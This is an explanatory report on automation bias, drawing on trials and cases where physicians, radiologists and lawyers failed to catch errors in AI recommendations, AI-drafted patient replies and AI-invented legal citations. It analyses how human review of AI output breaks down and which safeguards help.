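The two average scores differ by 11.6 points, but the researchers report an effect of 14.0 points. The larger number comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups other than the advice. Random assignment makes groups equal on average, but with 22 people in each, one group can easily end up with somewhat stronger doctors. If that was the group with the flawed advice, the raw gap would understate the damage, and the adjustment would add the missing 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted effect runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points. It includes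 the raw gap, so the two figures don't conflict, but it is wide enough that the 14-point estimate is imprecise.

Both figures also average over six vignettes, only three of which contained errors. If the planted errors did not affect the other three, the loss on the flawed vignettes was twice as large, about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the loss among those who did was around 40 points. This rough estimate is in the same range as the drops of 36 to 60 points in the mammogram experiment.

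A newer model might not have changed the result, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The trial measures how doctors respond to wrong recommendations, regardless of how often a model makes them. A better model would make fewer errors, but doctors might then be less watchful for them.

The trial did not test whether AI training works, because every participant had taken the course and there was no untrained group for comparison. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect physicians against wrong AI output, but physicians might have done even worse without it.

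The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the 14-point gap may be the benefit that the other physicians got from good recommendations. An earlier trial that Sánchez reviews suggests that this benefit can be small. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. If the benefit was equally small for the physicians in Pakistan, most of the gap would be harm from wrong recommendations. But the two trials used different cases, doctors and models. Only adding a group without AI to the Pakistan trial could show how much of the gap was harm.

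Evidence that the AI is wrong may not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which an AI wrongly sorted patients into two groups. In the first, a treatment worked moderately well, and equally so, in both groups. In the second, it worked in neither. The physicians had information that contradicted the AI but stuck with its classification, and in the second experiment they did not notice that the treatment was useless. The volunteers in the dot experiment learned from feedback within 50 rounds, but they were told after every round whether the AI had been right. A doctor usually has to infer from a series of patients that the software is wrong.

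### Colour codes for doubtful recommendations

Qazi and colleagues (2026) then tested whether a warning attached to each recommendation would work better than general training. Their follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again used six vignettes with errors in three of the recommendations. All 72 physicians had received AI training, and the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians, the control group, saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for the specific recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

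According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each give a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is above that but under 100%, and green only at 100%. The researchers use three models because any single one may be overconfident.

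The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This average covers both right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show how much the cues helped with each. If the cues made no difference on the three right recommendations, the gain on the three wrong ones was about 15 points. But a warning can also put people off right advice, as it did in the city-photo experiment. If the cues did the same here and lowered scores on the right recommendations by 5 points, the gain on the wrong ones was about 20 points.

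The trial also tested the two cues only in combination. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a reminder of the model's accuracy on medical tests probably made it seem more accurate than it was in these six cases. This suggests that the colours caused most of the effect, but a trial would need to test each cue separately to confirm it.

The usefulness of colour-coding AI recommendations by confidence depends on how accurate the confidence ratings are. In an example with invented numbers, 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong. Without colours, a physician catches 50% of the errors. With them, the physician catches 80% of the errors marked red and 30% of the rest.

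| Colours | Wrong recommendations marked red | Wrong recommendations caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 |
| Well calibrated | 7 of 10 | 6.5 |
| Overconfident | 2 of 10 | 4 |

Physicians catch fewer errors with overconfident colours than with no colours, because an orange or green light discourages a second look. If the colours are too cautious and nearly everything is red, physicians will either reject good recommendations or start to ignore the light.

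Averaging three models helps with errors that only one of them makes, but not when all three are confidently wrong about the same case, which can easily happen when they were trained on similar medical texts. The trial probably understates this problem because people planted its errors, and other models have a fair chance of detecting that a planted recommendation doesn't fit the case. Other language models are more likely to rate an error as plausible when a language model made it by itself.

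Physicians also respond to signals that weren't designed as confidence scores, such as cited sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician adopted its answer 34% of the time if no cited source seemed to support it and 77% if one did. But when the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if no cited source seemed to support the model and 35% if one did.

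The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, and that support was not randomly assigned, so wrong answers that seemed well sourced may also have been more plausible in other ways. Still, a citation seems to have much the same effect as a high confidence figure.

### Would bad advice from a colleague do the same?

One objection to these trials is that they may not show anything specific to AI, because bad information from any source can mislead doctors. A physician who reads a colleague's confident but wrong note, or a misleading referral letter, may also settle on the wrong diagnosis. On this view, the Pakistani trial measured the effect of wrong information and labeled it automation bias.

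The objection is right about the trial's design. Both groups received recommendations from ChatGPT and differed in whether those recommendations contained errors. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would need a control group that gets the same flawed recommendations under the name of a human colleague. If physicians made as many mistakes with the colleague's advice as with the AI's, the effect would not be specific to automation. If they made more mistakes with the AI's advice, the difference would measure automation bias. A group with no advice would show how much harm either source does.

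Such a trial should also include correct recommendations from both sources. Physicians might follow an AI's errors more often only because they follow all of its recommendations more often, which could be reasonable if the system is good. The choice of colleague also matters, since few doctors treat a professor's opinion and a student's the same way.

The answer would affect the remedy more than the size of the harm. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much even if a human note would have misled the doctor equally. But if doctors are vulnerable to plausible wrong information whatever its source, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI will achieve little. It would make more sense to have them examine the patient and commit to a diagnosis before they read anyone's advice. The proposed control group also would not capture the difference in scale between a colleague's mistake, which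 affects a few patients, and a software mistake, which can be repeated in every hospital that uses the software.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

None of the experiments so far measured whether patients end up better or worse off when doctors work with AI. Sweden's breast-screening programme offers much better evidence. Ordinarily two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either sees something suspicious, radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, distinguish three ways to add AI: replacing one of the two radiologists, sorting the mammograms by risk, or showing the AI's assessment to the radiologists while they read.

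They tested the last of these with a commercial system and 758 old mammograms, half of them from women who turned out to have cancer. Three breast radiologists shared the mammograms, reading them first without the AI and again with it six weeks later.

| | Cancers found (of 379) | Healthy women correctly cleared (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 307 | 255 |
| Radiologists shown the AI's assessment | 284 | 326 |
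| AI alone, before any discussion | 261 | 364 |

The radiologists' results moved closer to the AI's in both respects. They recalled many fewer healthy women, but they missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI and found only 16 that they had missed without it. Most changes of mind were from suspicious to clear, and they were especially common where the radiologist had seen only a subtle sign. The average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

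The set contained so many cancers that the radiologists had become quick to suspect one, while the manufacturer's system used a threshold meant for ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. In ordinary screening, the extra specificity would benefit far more women than the lost sensitivity would harm. But in the case of the 39 lost cancers, reviewers clearly gave up a correct answer because the software flagged nothing.

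The MASAI trial, also in Sweden, used AI mainly to sort mammograms. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the score and, in the higher-risk images, marks on suspicious areas.

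Sánchez brings together the trial's three sets of results, including the final set, on interval cancers. These are cancers found between screenings, some of which the radiologists could have caught earlier.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
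| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, about as much as expected from how the work was divided. If one mammogram in ten goes to two radiologists and the rest go to one, 100 mammograms need 110 readings instead of 200, a drop of 45%.

The interval cancers are the most important result for judging the scheme's safety. If the AI had led radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise have caught, more of these cancers should have come to light later. The AI group had slightly fewer, though the difference could be chance (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore establishes that AI-supported reading was not substantially worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or had grown beyond an early stage (38 against 48), though the researchers report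 these counts only as a description.

A wrong risk score does less harm than a wrong suggested diagnosis. Suppose one radiologist finds 70% of the cancers visible on a mammogram, and two working independently find 91%. If the software gives a cancer too low a score, one radiologist reads the image instead of two, and the chance of finding the cancer falls from 91% to 70%. But that radiologist still has to examine the image and reach a conclusion. By contrast, inexperienced readers given a wrong suggestion in the mammogram experiment had a 20% chance of reaching the right answer. The comparison assumes that a low score doesn't also make the single radiologist careless, which is a risk if the radiologist can see the score.

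The software's score determines whether each mammogram gets one reader or two, and no person checks that choice. But a radiologist still decides whether to recall the woman.

MASAI is consistent with the experiments that planted errors. Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong suggestions, which they gave for 30% of the images in the main set. MASAI measured the effect across all women, most of whom the software presumably scored sensibly. A system can mislead radiologists badly on its rare errors and still help them find more cancers overall. The overall effect matters more to a health service deciding whether to adopt AI, and it favours the Swedish scheme.

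The trial did not compare different ways of using the same software, so it can't separate the benefit of sending high-risk mammograms to two readers from that of the marks on the images. It also can't show how the same radiologists would have done with a plain verdict of "cancer" or "no cancer". The trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Some of the additional cancers found with AI may be overdiagnosed.

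## Doctors approving AI-drafted replies to patients

Hospitals also use AI to help answer questions that patients send their doctors through online portals. The hospital's record system has a language model draft a reply, and a clinician checks the draft before it is sent. Epic Systems, a large maker of health-record software, announced a pilot of this feature in April 2023, and many US health systems have since adopted it, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology. The main attraction is saving time. *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, by Biro and Ratwani, cites studies in which primary care physicians received almost 50 patient messages a day.

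*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum et al., 2025) describes the workflow at a Dutch university hospital. The software sorts each message into one of four categories (general questions, test results, medications or paperwork). It then sends GPT-4 the message, instructions for that category, and details from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies and current medication. The clinician sees the draft beside the patient's message and can start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software does not let anyone send the draft straight to the patient.

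AI-drafted replies to patients are the clearest case of an output treated as a draft, and the clinician can change every word. The clinician can also check the draft against the patient's message, which is independent evidence.

Approval can still be a formality. At UC San Diego Health, replies that started from an AI draft told patients by default that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes a draft that already contains that line, so the line doesn't show that anyone changed the draft.

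### Four wrong drafts

Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

| Error in the draft | What could have exposed it |
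|---|---|
| A misspelt medication name | Close reading, or the patient's medication list |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Current guidance |
| No urgency about a possible blood clot | The symptoms in the patient's message |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis taken for a stomach bug | The symptoms in the patient's message |

Diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, can kill within days if untreated. Only five of the 20 physicians dealt with that error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix each error, so five to seven did fix it. That detection rate of 25% to 35% is close to the rates of the less experienced radiologists who saw wrong mammogram ratings.

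One physician corrected all four errors. If 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis and at least 13 missed each of the other three errors, the group made at most 26 of 80 possible corrections. Without that one physician, the rest made at most 22 of 76, or 29%.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that, in a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 physicians had sent a patient at least one error, at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had done so.

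Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. Fourteen of the 18 contained no planted error, and the physicians weren't told which four did. Biro and Ratwani add that a plausible diagnosis in the draft makes it harder to think of a less likely one. They suggest that software could highlight critical passages, such as medication names. This might have helped physicians notice the misspelt drug, but software can't highlight a warning that the draft leaves out.

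Omissions are a problem in other medical drafts too. Biro and Ratwani also had physicians correct visit notes that AI had written from recorded conversations, and the most common error was leaving out something said during the visit. *For the record*, a review of such note-taking tools, explains that the reviewer has to notice what is missing instead of correcting what is there. It also cites a much better result for human review of speech-recognition notes, where clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking a transcript is probably easier because a doctor who dictated the note knows what it should contain, whereas a doctor reading a drafted reply has to work out the right answer.

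The simulation had no group that answered the messages without AI, so it can't show how many physicians would have recognised the ketoacidosis unaided. Doctors may also do better with patients they know, or worse at the end of a long day. The simulation included only four errors, so the 25–35% range may not hold for other kinds of mistake.

### How much of the draft survives editing

*The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) gives an early estimate of how often AI drafts are dangerous before doctors review them, based on a 2023 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 wrote 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients, an oncologist edited them to be realistic, and GPT-4 drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered questions themselves, then edited the drafts until they were fit to send.

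In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the oncologist judged that the unedited draft could cause severe harm, and in one (0.6%) that it could cause death. Most of the dangerous drafts got the urgency wrong, typically by failing to tell the patient to seek care at once. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are not an estimate for current models. Because 56 of the drafts received two ratings and the other 44 received one, the percentages are shares of ratings, not of drafts.

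The edited replies were similar to the drafts in length and content. The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. Two other physicians classified the content of the replies, using categories such as instructions to come in, education and self-care advice. The content of the edited replies differed significantly from that of the oncologists' own replies (p < 0.0001) but did not differ significantly from that of the drafts (p = 0.81).

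The drafts probably improved the replies in some ways. The hospital group Mass General Brigham notes that the oncologists often kept the educational content, which suggests that they found it useful. But the drafts were also less likely than the oncologists' own replies to tell patients to come in or to say what the doctor would do next. If the oncologists had used the drafts only to phrase their own advice better, they should have added both back when editing.

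The oncologists also agreed with each other more when they edited AI drafts than when they wrote their own replies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. More consistent advice is good for patients if the draft is right, but if it is wrong, a second doctor who starts from the same text is less likely to disagree with it. Chen and colleagues ask whether the model is then supporting the doctor's decision or making it.

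### About 50 risky replies per thousand

Combining the two experiments' results in the review formula from the start of this report gives a rough estimate of how many risky drafts would still be sent. If 7.1% of 1,000 drafts are risky, that makes 71. If reviewers miss 65% to 75% of those, 46 to 53 are still sent.

This is only an illustration, because the two numbers measure different things. The 7.1% comes from oncologists rating cancer questions, and the miss rate from primary care physicians reading general ones. More importantly, the 7.1% counts only dangers the oncologists noticed, so it makes little sense to apply a miss rate to it. The oncologists were also answering survey questions about harm, which may have made them more watchful than a doctor clearing an inbox.

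The calculation also assumes that clinicians use every draft. If they used a random 20%, about 10 risky replies would go out instead of 50. If they tended to reject the worst drafts, the number would be lower still.

### Few drafts used, most of them edited

In practice, clinicians have mostly ignored the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, seven of them in live record systems. In the pilots that reported use, the average was no higher than 20%. In one pilot, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a larger review by many of the same researchers, also reports low adoption and a near-universal need for edits.

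These numbers may be less reassuring than they look next to the simulation, where 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the drafts with errors unedited. If the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used almost as the model wrote them.

Uptake was higher in the Dutch pilot, where clinicians started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%). In 302 of those, they rewrote the draft until less than 10% of the wording matched. In the other 227, they typically kept most of it, with a median overlap of 86% on one measure. So about a quarter of all replies relied substantially on the model's text, and the average amount of editing is little evidence of how closely anyone checked those replies. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take their results as a sign of safe use, but they measured only word overlap and time and did not count errors.

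A clinician can edit a draft heavily and still miss its substantive errors. In the simulation, at least 13 physicians missed the error in each wrong draft, and at most nine sent that draft unedited, so at least four changed the text but left the error in. A doctor can shorten the greeting and add an appointment date without considering whether a child with a "stomach bug" needs to go to an emergency department.

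Some edits clearly change the substance of a draft. In an example from Tai-Seale and colleagues, the draft reply to a patient with elbow pain suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the opening pleasantry, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. But a few examples can't establish how often physicians catch problems in the drafts.

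Starting from a blank reply is probably a better safeguard than editing, because the clinician has to compose an answer. It is imperfect because the AI's draft is usually already on the screen. At UC San Diego, the draft typically appeared within a minute after the patient's message arrived, so a doctor would seldom open a message before the draft was ready.

### What the drafts leave out

In July 2026, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth presented *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, an analysis of how much editing AI-drafted replies need. They started from 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural US health system. They used 144,000 of these to train models and tested drafted replies to 700 messages, some of them partly synthetic. Software compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and estimated what the clinician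 would have to delete and add, but no clinician edited a draft in this test.

The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, given instructions on what a good reply contains. Its drafts matched 43% of the clinician's reply, but only 20% of the draft was worth keeping. A score that combines the two came to 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored 0.24. A low score therefore often reflects a difference in judgment or taste, so the amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors a draft contains.

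Safety is easier to judge from the kind of content that differed. The drafts in this table come from three small models that a hospital could run itself, without special training or instructions.

| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

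(Some of the clinicians were paid to write ideal replies, so busy clinicians may ask fewer questions than this.)

An AI draft is overconfident, even if mildly worded, when it explains a symptom that a doctor would ask about. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft would have prompted that question, so a reviewer who only looked for false statements would probably have approved it.

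### Why a thorough check may not pay

Hospitals want drafts to save time, but checking them takes time too. Suppose a doctor reads 240 words a minute and types 40. Typing a reply of 34 words, the oncologists' average, takes 51 seconds. Reading a draft of 169 words, GPT-4's average, takes 42 seconds. That leaves nine seconds to verify and edit the draft before using it takes longer than typing a reply. These figures exclude the time needed to think about the patient's problem, which a doctor should spend either way. A doctor who skips that thinking can save much more time but hasn't really checked the draft.

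In live pilots, AI drafts saved clinicians little or no time. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started blank. But they took 53 seconds to begin their reply instead of 34, and total time was about the same (153 and 157 seconds). At UC San Diego, access to drafts increased reading time by 22%, made replies 18% longer, and did not significantly change the time spent writing them. An NYU study found that drafts saved about 20 seconds per response, or 7%, though TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* notes that reviewing and editing might offset this saving.

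At UC San Diego, median reading time rose only from 26 seconds to 31 in the group that got the feature first. At 240 words a minute, five seconds is enough to read 20 words, and two of the drafts the researchers published are over 100 words long. The increase leaves little time for careful checking of every draft, but it doesn't prove that anyone skimmed, because many of the messages may have had no draft, or one that the doctor ignored.

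Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, estimates that a clinician who has to edit 75% of a draft may spend more time and energy than if they had written the reply from scratch. He guesses that the share has to fall below 30% before drafts help substantially. It can fall that far because the drafts improve or because clinicians accept more of what a poor draft contains, and a hospital that measures only editing and response time can't tell which has happened.

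Clinicians in the pilots reported less mental effort and exhaustion, even where they saved no time. This is a real benefit for people with overfull inboxes, but it is harmless only if the effort they save is in wording the reply rather than in working through the problem.

Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that, where clinicians' judgments vary most, software could give them short prompts about what to cover instead of a finished reply. A reminder to ask about other symptoms takes a second or two to read, and the doctor still has to decide what to ask. The study did not test whether this would save time or prevent errors.

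## Lawyers filing briefs with invented citations

A lawyer can check an AI-drafted brief for invented cases by searching for each cited decision, which usually takes less than a minute. This is easier than checking an AI-drafted reply to a patient, which requires a doctor to work out what the right answer would be. Even so, courts keep finding briefs that cite invented cases.

### Why an invented citation looks real

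In a US case citation, "908 F.3d 49" means page 49 of volume 908 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. In August 2025, a New York lawyer cited that page for a case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast* to make a point about consumer law. Judge Katherine Polk Failla reports in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) that the page belongs to a decision upholding a criminal conviction. The brief gave a second citation for the case, which leads to a dispute about retail pet stores.

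Language models can easily produce invented citations because real ones all follow the same template, as the French researcher Damien Charlotin explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The template has no place for a word like "probably", which a drafted diagnosis can include, so a citation looks equally certain whether or not the case is real. Since no lawyer knows every past case, an unfamiliar name is no reason to suspect that a citation is invented.

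Invented citations are a very clear example of misplaced confidence. Reviewers of the mammograms and patient messages may have missed errors because the errors were hard to detect. An invented case is easy to detect by looking it up, so a lawyer who misses one almost certainly didn't check.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and imposed a $5,000 penalty. He attached the text of one fake decision to his opinion. A librarian recalls in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, at first imported this text and added links to other fake cases. They removed it within days, but a search can still mislead a reviewer when the database itself contains errors.

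Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, which had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The legal-data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 US entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Lawyers are the better test of review because they are trained to check citations and have a professional duty to do so.

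### Three rounds of AI review

Steven Feldman, the lawyer who cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, had already filed a worse brief in the same lawsuit. He represented Affable Avenue, one of several companies the toy maker Flycatcher was suing for trademark infringement. His June 2025 brief asking the court to dismiss the claims cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist.

Under oath, Feldman said he had found cases through Google and then had AI programs review the brief three times. He had not had time to visit a law library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis, and he admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself. Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases but found much of Feldman's explanation incoherent, so the AI reviews may not have happened as he described. But by his own account, no person had compared the brief with the decisions it cited.

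Feldman also complained to another lawyer that his research tools "did not flag the inaccuracies". This is an omission error, because he took the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong.

The other lawyer was Joel MacMull, who represented a different defendant. Feldman filed the brief on a Friday, and by Sunday MacMull had sent him a list of at least 13 nonexistent cases, along with eight real cases that did not contain the quotations attributed to them. One attentive reader found nearly all the invented cases in a weekend. Feldman then asked MacMull to check the corrected draft. MacMull refused and reported the errors to the court.

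The warning did not change how Feldman worked. When Failla ordered him to explain himself, he replied with a document that attributed to *Mata* a sentence that does not appear in it. His next brief cited the nonexistent *Himmelstein* case. In February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its defence. A client is bound by its lawyer's mistakes in court, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remaining option is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice.

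In October 2026, Failla awarded MacMull $38,877.59 for his work on the false citations, according to National Law Review (2026). She had reduced his fees by 10%, largely because Feldman worked alone and had limited means. The reported amounts imply about 73 hours of work at $575 an hour, including the time MacMull spent claiming the money. At a minute per citation, Feldman could have looked up all 60 cases in an hour.

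### When each reviewer leaves the check to the other

Feldman worked alone, but a large firm with several reviewers can make the same mistake. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, in which a firm of about 440 lawyers filed a post-trial brief that cited an invented case. The partner who drafted the passage had 11 years' experience and had used ChatGPT. She told the court she knew that AI could hallucinate, but not that it could make up case law. She also knew that other partners, including the lead counsel, would review her work before filing.

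In one Illinois case, lawyers reviewed a brief containing invented citations, but the lead counsel said he did not consider checking the cases to be part of his final review. In December 2025, the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and an individual attorney to pay $10,000.

The two explanations are compatible. The partner could expect her colleagues to notice a bad citation, and the lead counsel could expect that whoever cited a case had read it. His assumption used to be fairly safe, because a lawyer who found a case in a database normally had it on screen. With ChatGPT, a citation can get into a brief without anyone having seen the case. The firm's policy required lawyers who used AI to review its output meticulously, which may have led later reviewers to assume that someone already had.

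People do less when they think someone else will act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. It can make two reviewers worse than one. Suppose a reviewer who knows nobody else will check catches 80% of invented citations. Two such reviewers working independently would miss 4% (20% of 20%). If each relies on the other and checks a random half of the citations, each catches 40% and together they miss 36% (60% of 60%), nearly twice as many as one reviewer alone. In this example, adding a second reviewer lets more invented citations through if it lowers each person's detection rate below about 55%.

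The lead counsel in Illinois also argued that only one of the brief's 58 citations was false. The opposing lawyers then found errors that the firm had missed even after the first one came to light. In 14 places, the cited cases did not support what the firm had written, and some of the quotations and holdings (a holding is what a court decided) were made up. The opposing lawyers also found invented material in two of the firm's earlier filings.

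Other courts have also seen lawyers sign filings that someone else drafted. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an unlicensed law clerk in the Utah case *Garner v. Kadince* took a fake case from ChatGPT, and neither of the lawyers responsible reviewed the petition before filing it. In Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock warned in 2026 that local counsel, the locally admitted lawyers who help outside firms with their cases, should not act as a "rubberstamp." In a Delaware case that Keckley (2026) reports, local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional rules, and sanctioned the other two.

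A simple remedy is to assign one person to open every cited case, and to record that they did. Other reviewers can then focus on the argument without implying that they checked the sources.

### An error that a clerk caught

In a Louisiana personal injury case, a law clerk reviewed a brief that the lawyer had written with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and caught several fabricated quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI in legal practice.

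The clerk's discovery should have made the lawyer more suspicious of the whole brief, since a draft with several false quotations probably contains others. Instead, he fixed only the errors the clerk had found, and the replacement text was new AI output that nobody had checked.

Deleting a fake case may not be enough either. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers removed invented cases but kept the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. When lawyers delete an invented case, they also need to find a real one that supports the statement or delete the statement.

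### Opponents and judges as reviewers

MacMull, the Illinois plaintiffs' lawyers and the Utah respondents found errors that the filing side had missed. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York case, *LeTennier*, in which opposing counsel also found the fake citations and the court imposed a $5,000 sanction for them.

Opposing lawyers have a stronger incentive to check a brief's citations than the lawyer who wrote it, because finding a fake case gives them an argument, while the writer would have to do more research, perhaps the night before a deadline. This means somebody in a court case is usually looking for errors. By contrast, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites research on service workers in which the main reason for not validating AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

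(MacMull's position was unusual, because his client also wanted the court to dismiss Flycatcher's claims. He told Feldman that ethical rules would oblige him to report the errors.)

But an opponent reads the brief only after it has been filed, when the court and the other parties have to spend time on it. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025) notes that opponents waste hours looking for cases that don't exist, while judges have to keep those cases out of their opinions. Judges don't always succeed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee publicly criticized two judges for publishing faulty rulings after AI hallucinations misled them.

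This protection is also uneven. In the Mississippi case, lawyers on both sides had filed briefs citing nonexistent cases. People without a lawyer may not know how to check an opponent's citations, or may lack access to the databases needed to do so. Judges can check citations themselves, but their time is limited, and AI makes filings quick to produce. A Washington state judge said in Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* that litigants who might once have filed one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes.

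Failla's fee award eases one of these problems by paying the lawyer who did the checking. But it came almost 16 months after MacMull reported the errors, and Failla reduced it because of Feldman's limited means, which shows that a court may not make the offender cover the whole cost.

### What the database can't show

Charlotin's database is the best record of this problem, but it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few where AI use remained unconfirmed. Charlotin does not try to track every fake citation, and an error that both the opponent and the judge missed leaves no decision to record. The database also omits invented citations that lawyers caught before filing, even for lawyers who are listed because they missed one.

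The database recorded 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026. Assuming one filing per decision, that corresponds to 470 affected filings if courts notice and write about 80% of them, or 3,760 if they notice and write about 10%. One of Charlotin's entries suggests that courts do leave errors unexamined. A Kansas judge issued a warning without establishing whether a brief contained invented material, and Charlotin's checking software found at least two instances.

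The trend is also hard to interpret. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 during 2026, and Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may have stopped writing about an error they now see every week. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. Decisions lag behind filings, by more than seven months in Feldman's case, so each quarter's count partly reflects how people used AI in earlier quarters.

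Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, since courts handle an enormous number of filings. But a low count of discovered errors doesn't prove that the true number is low.

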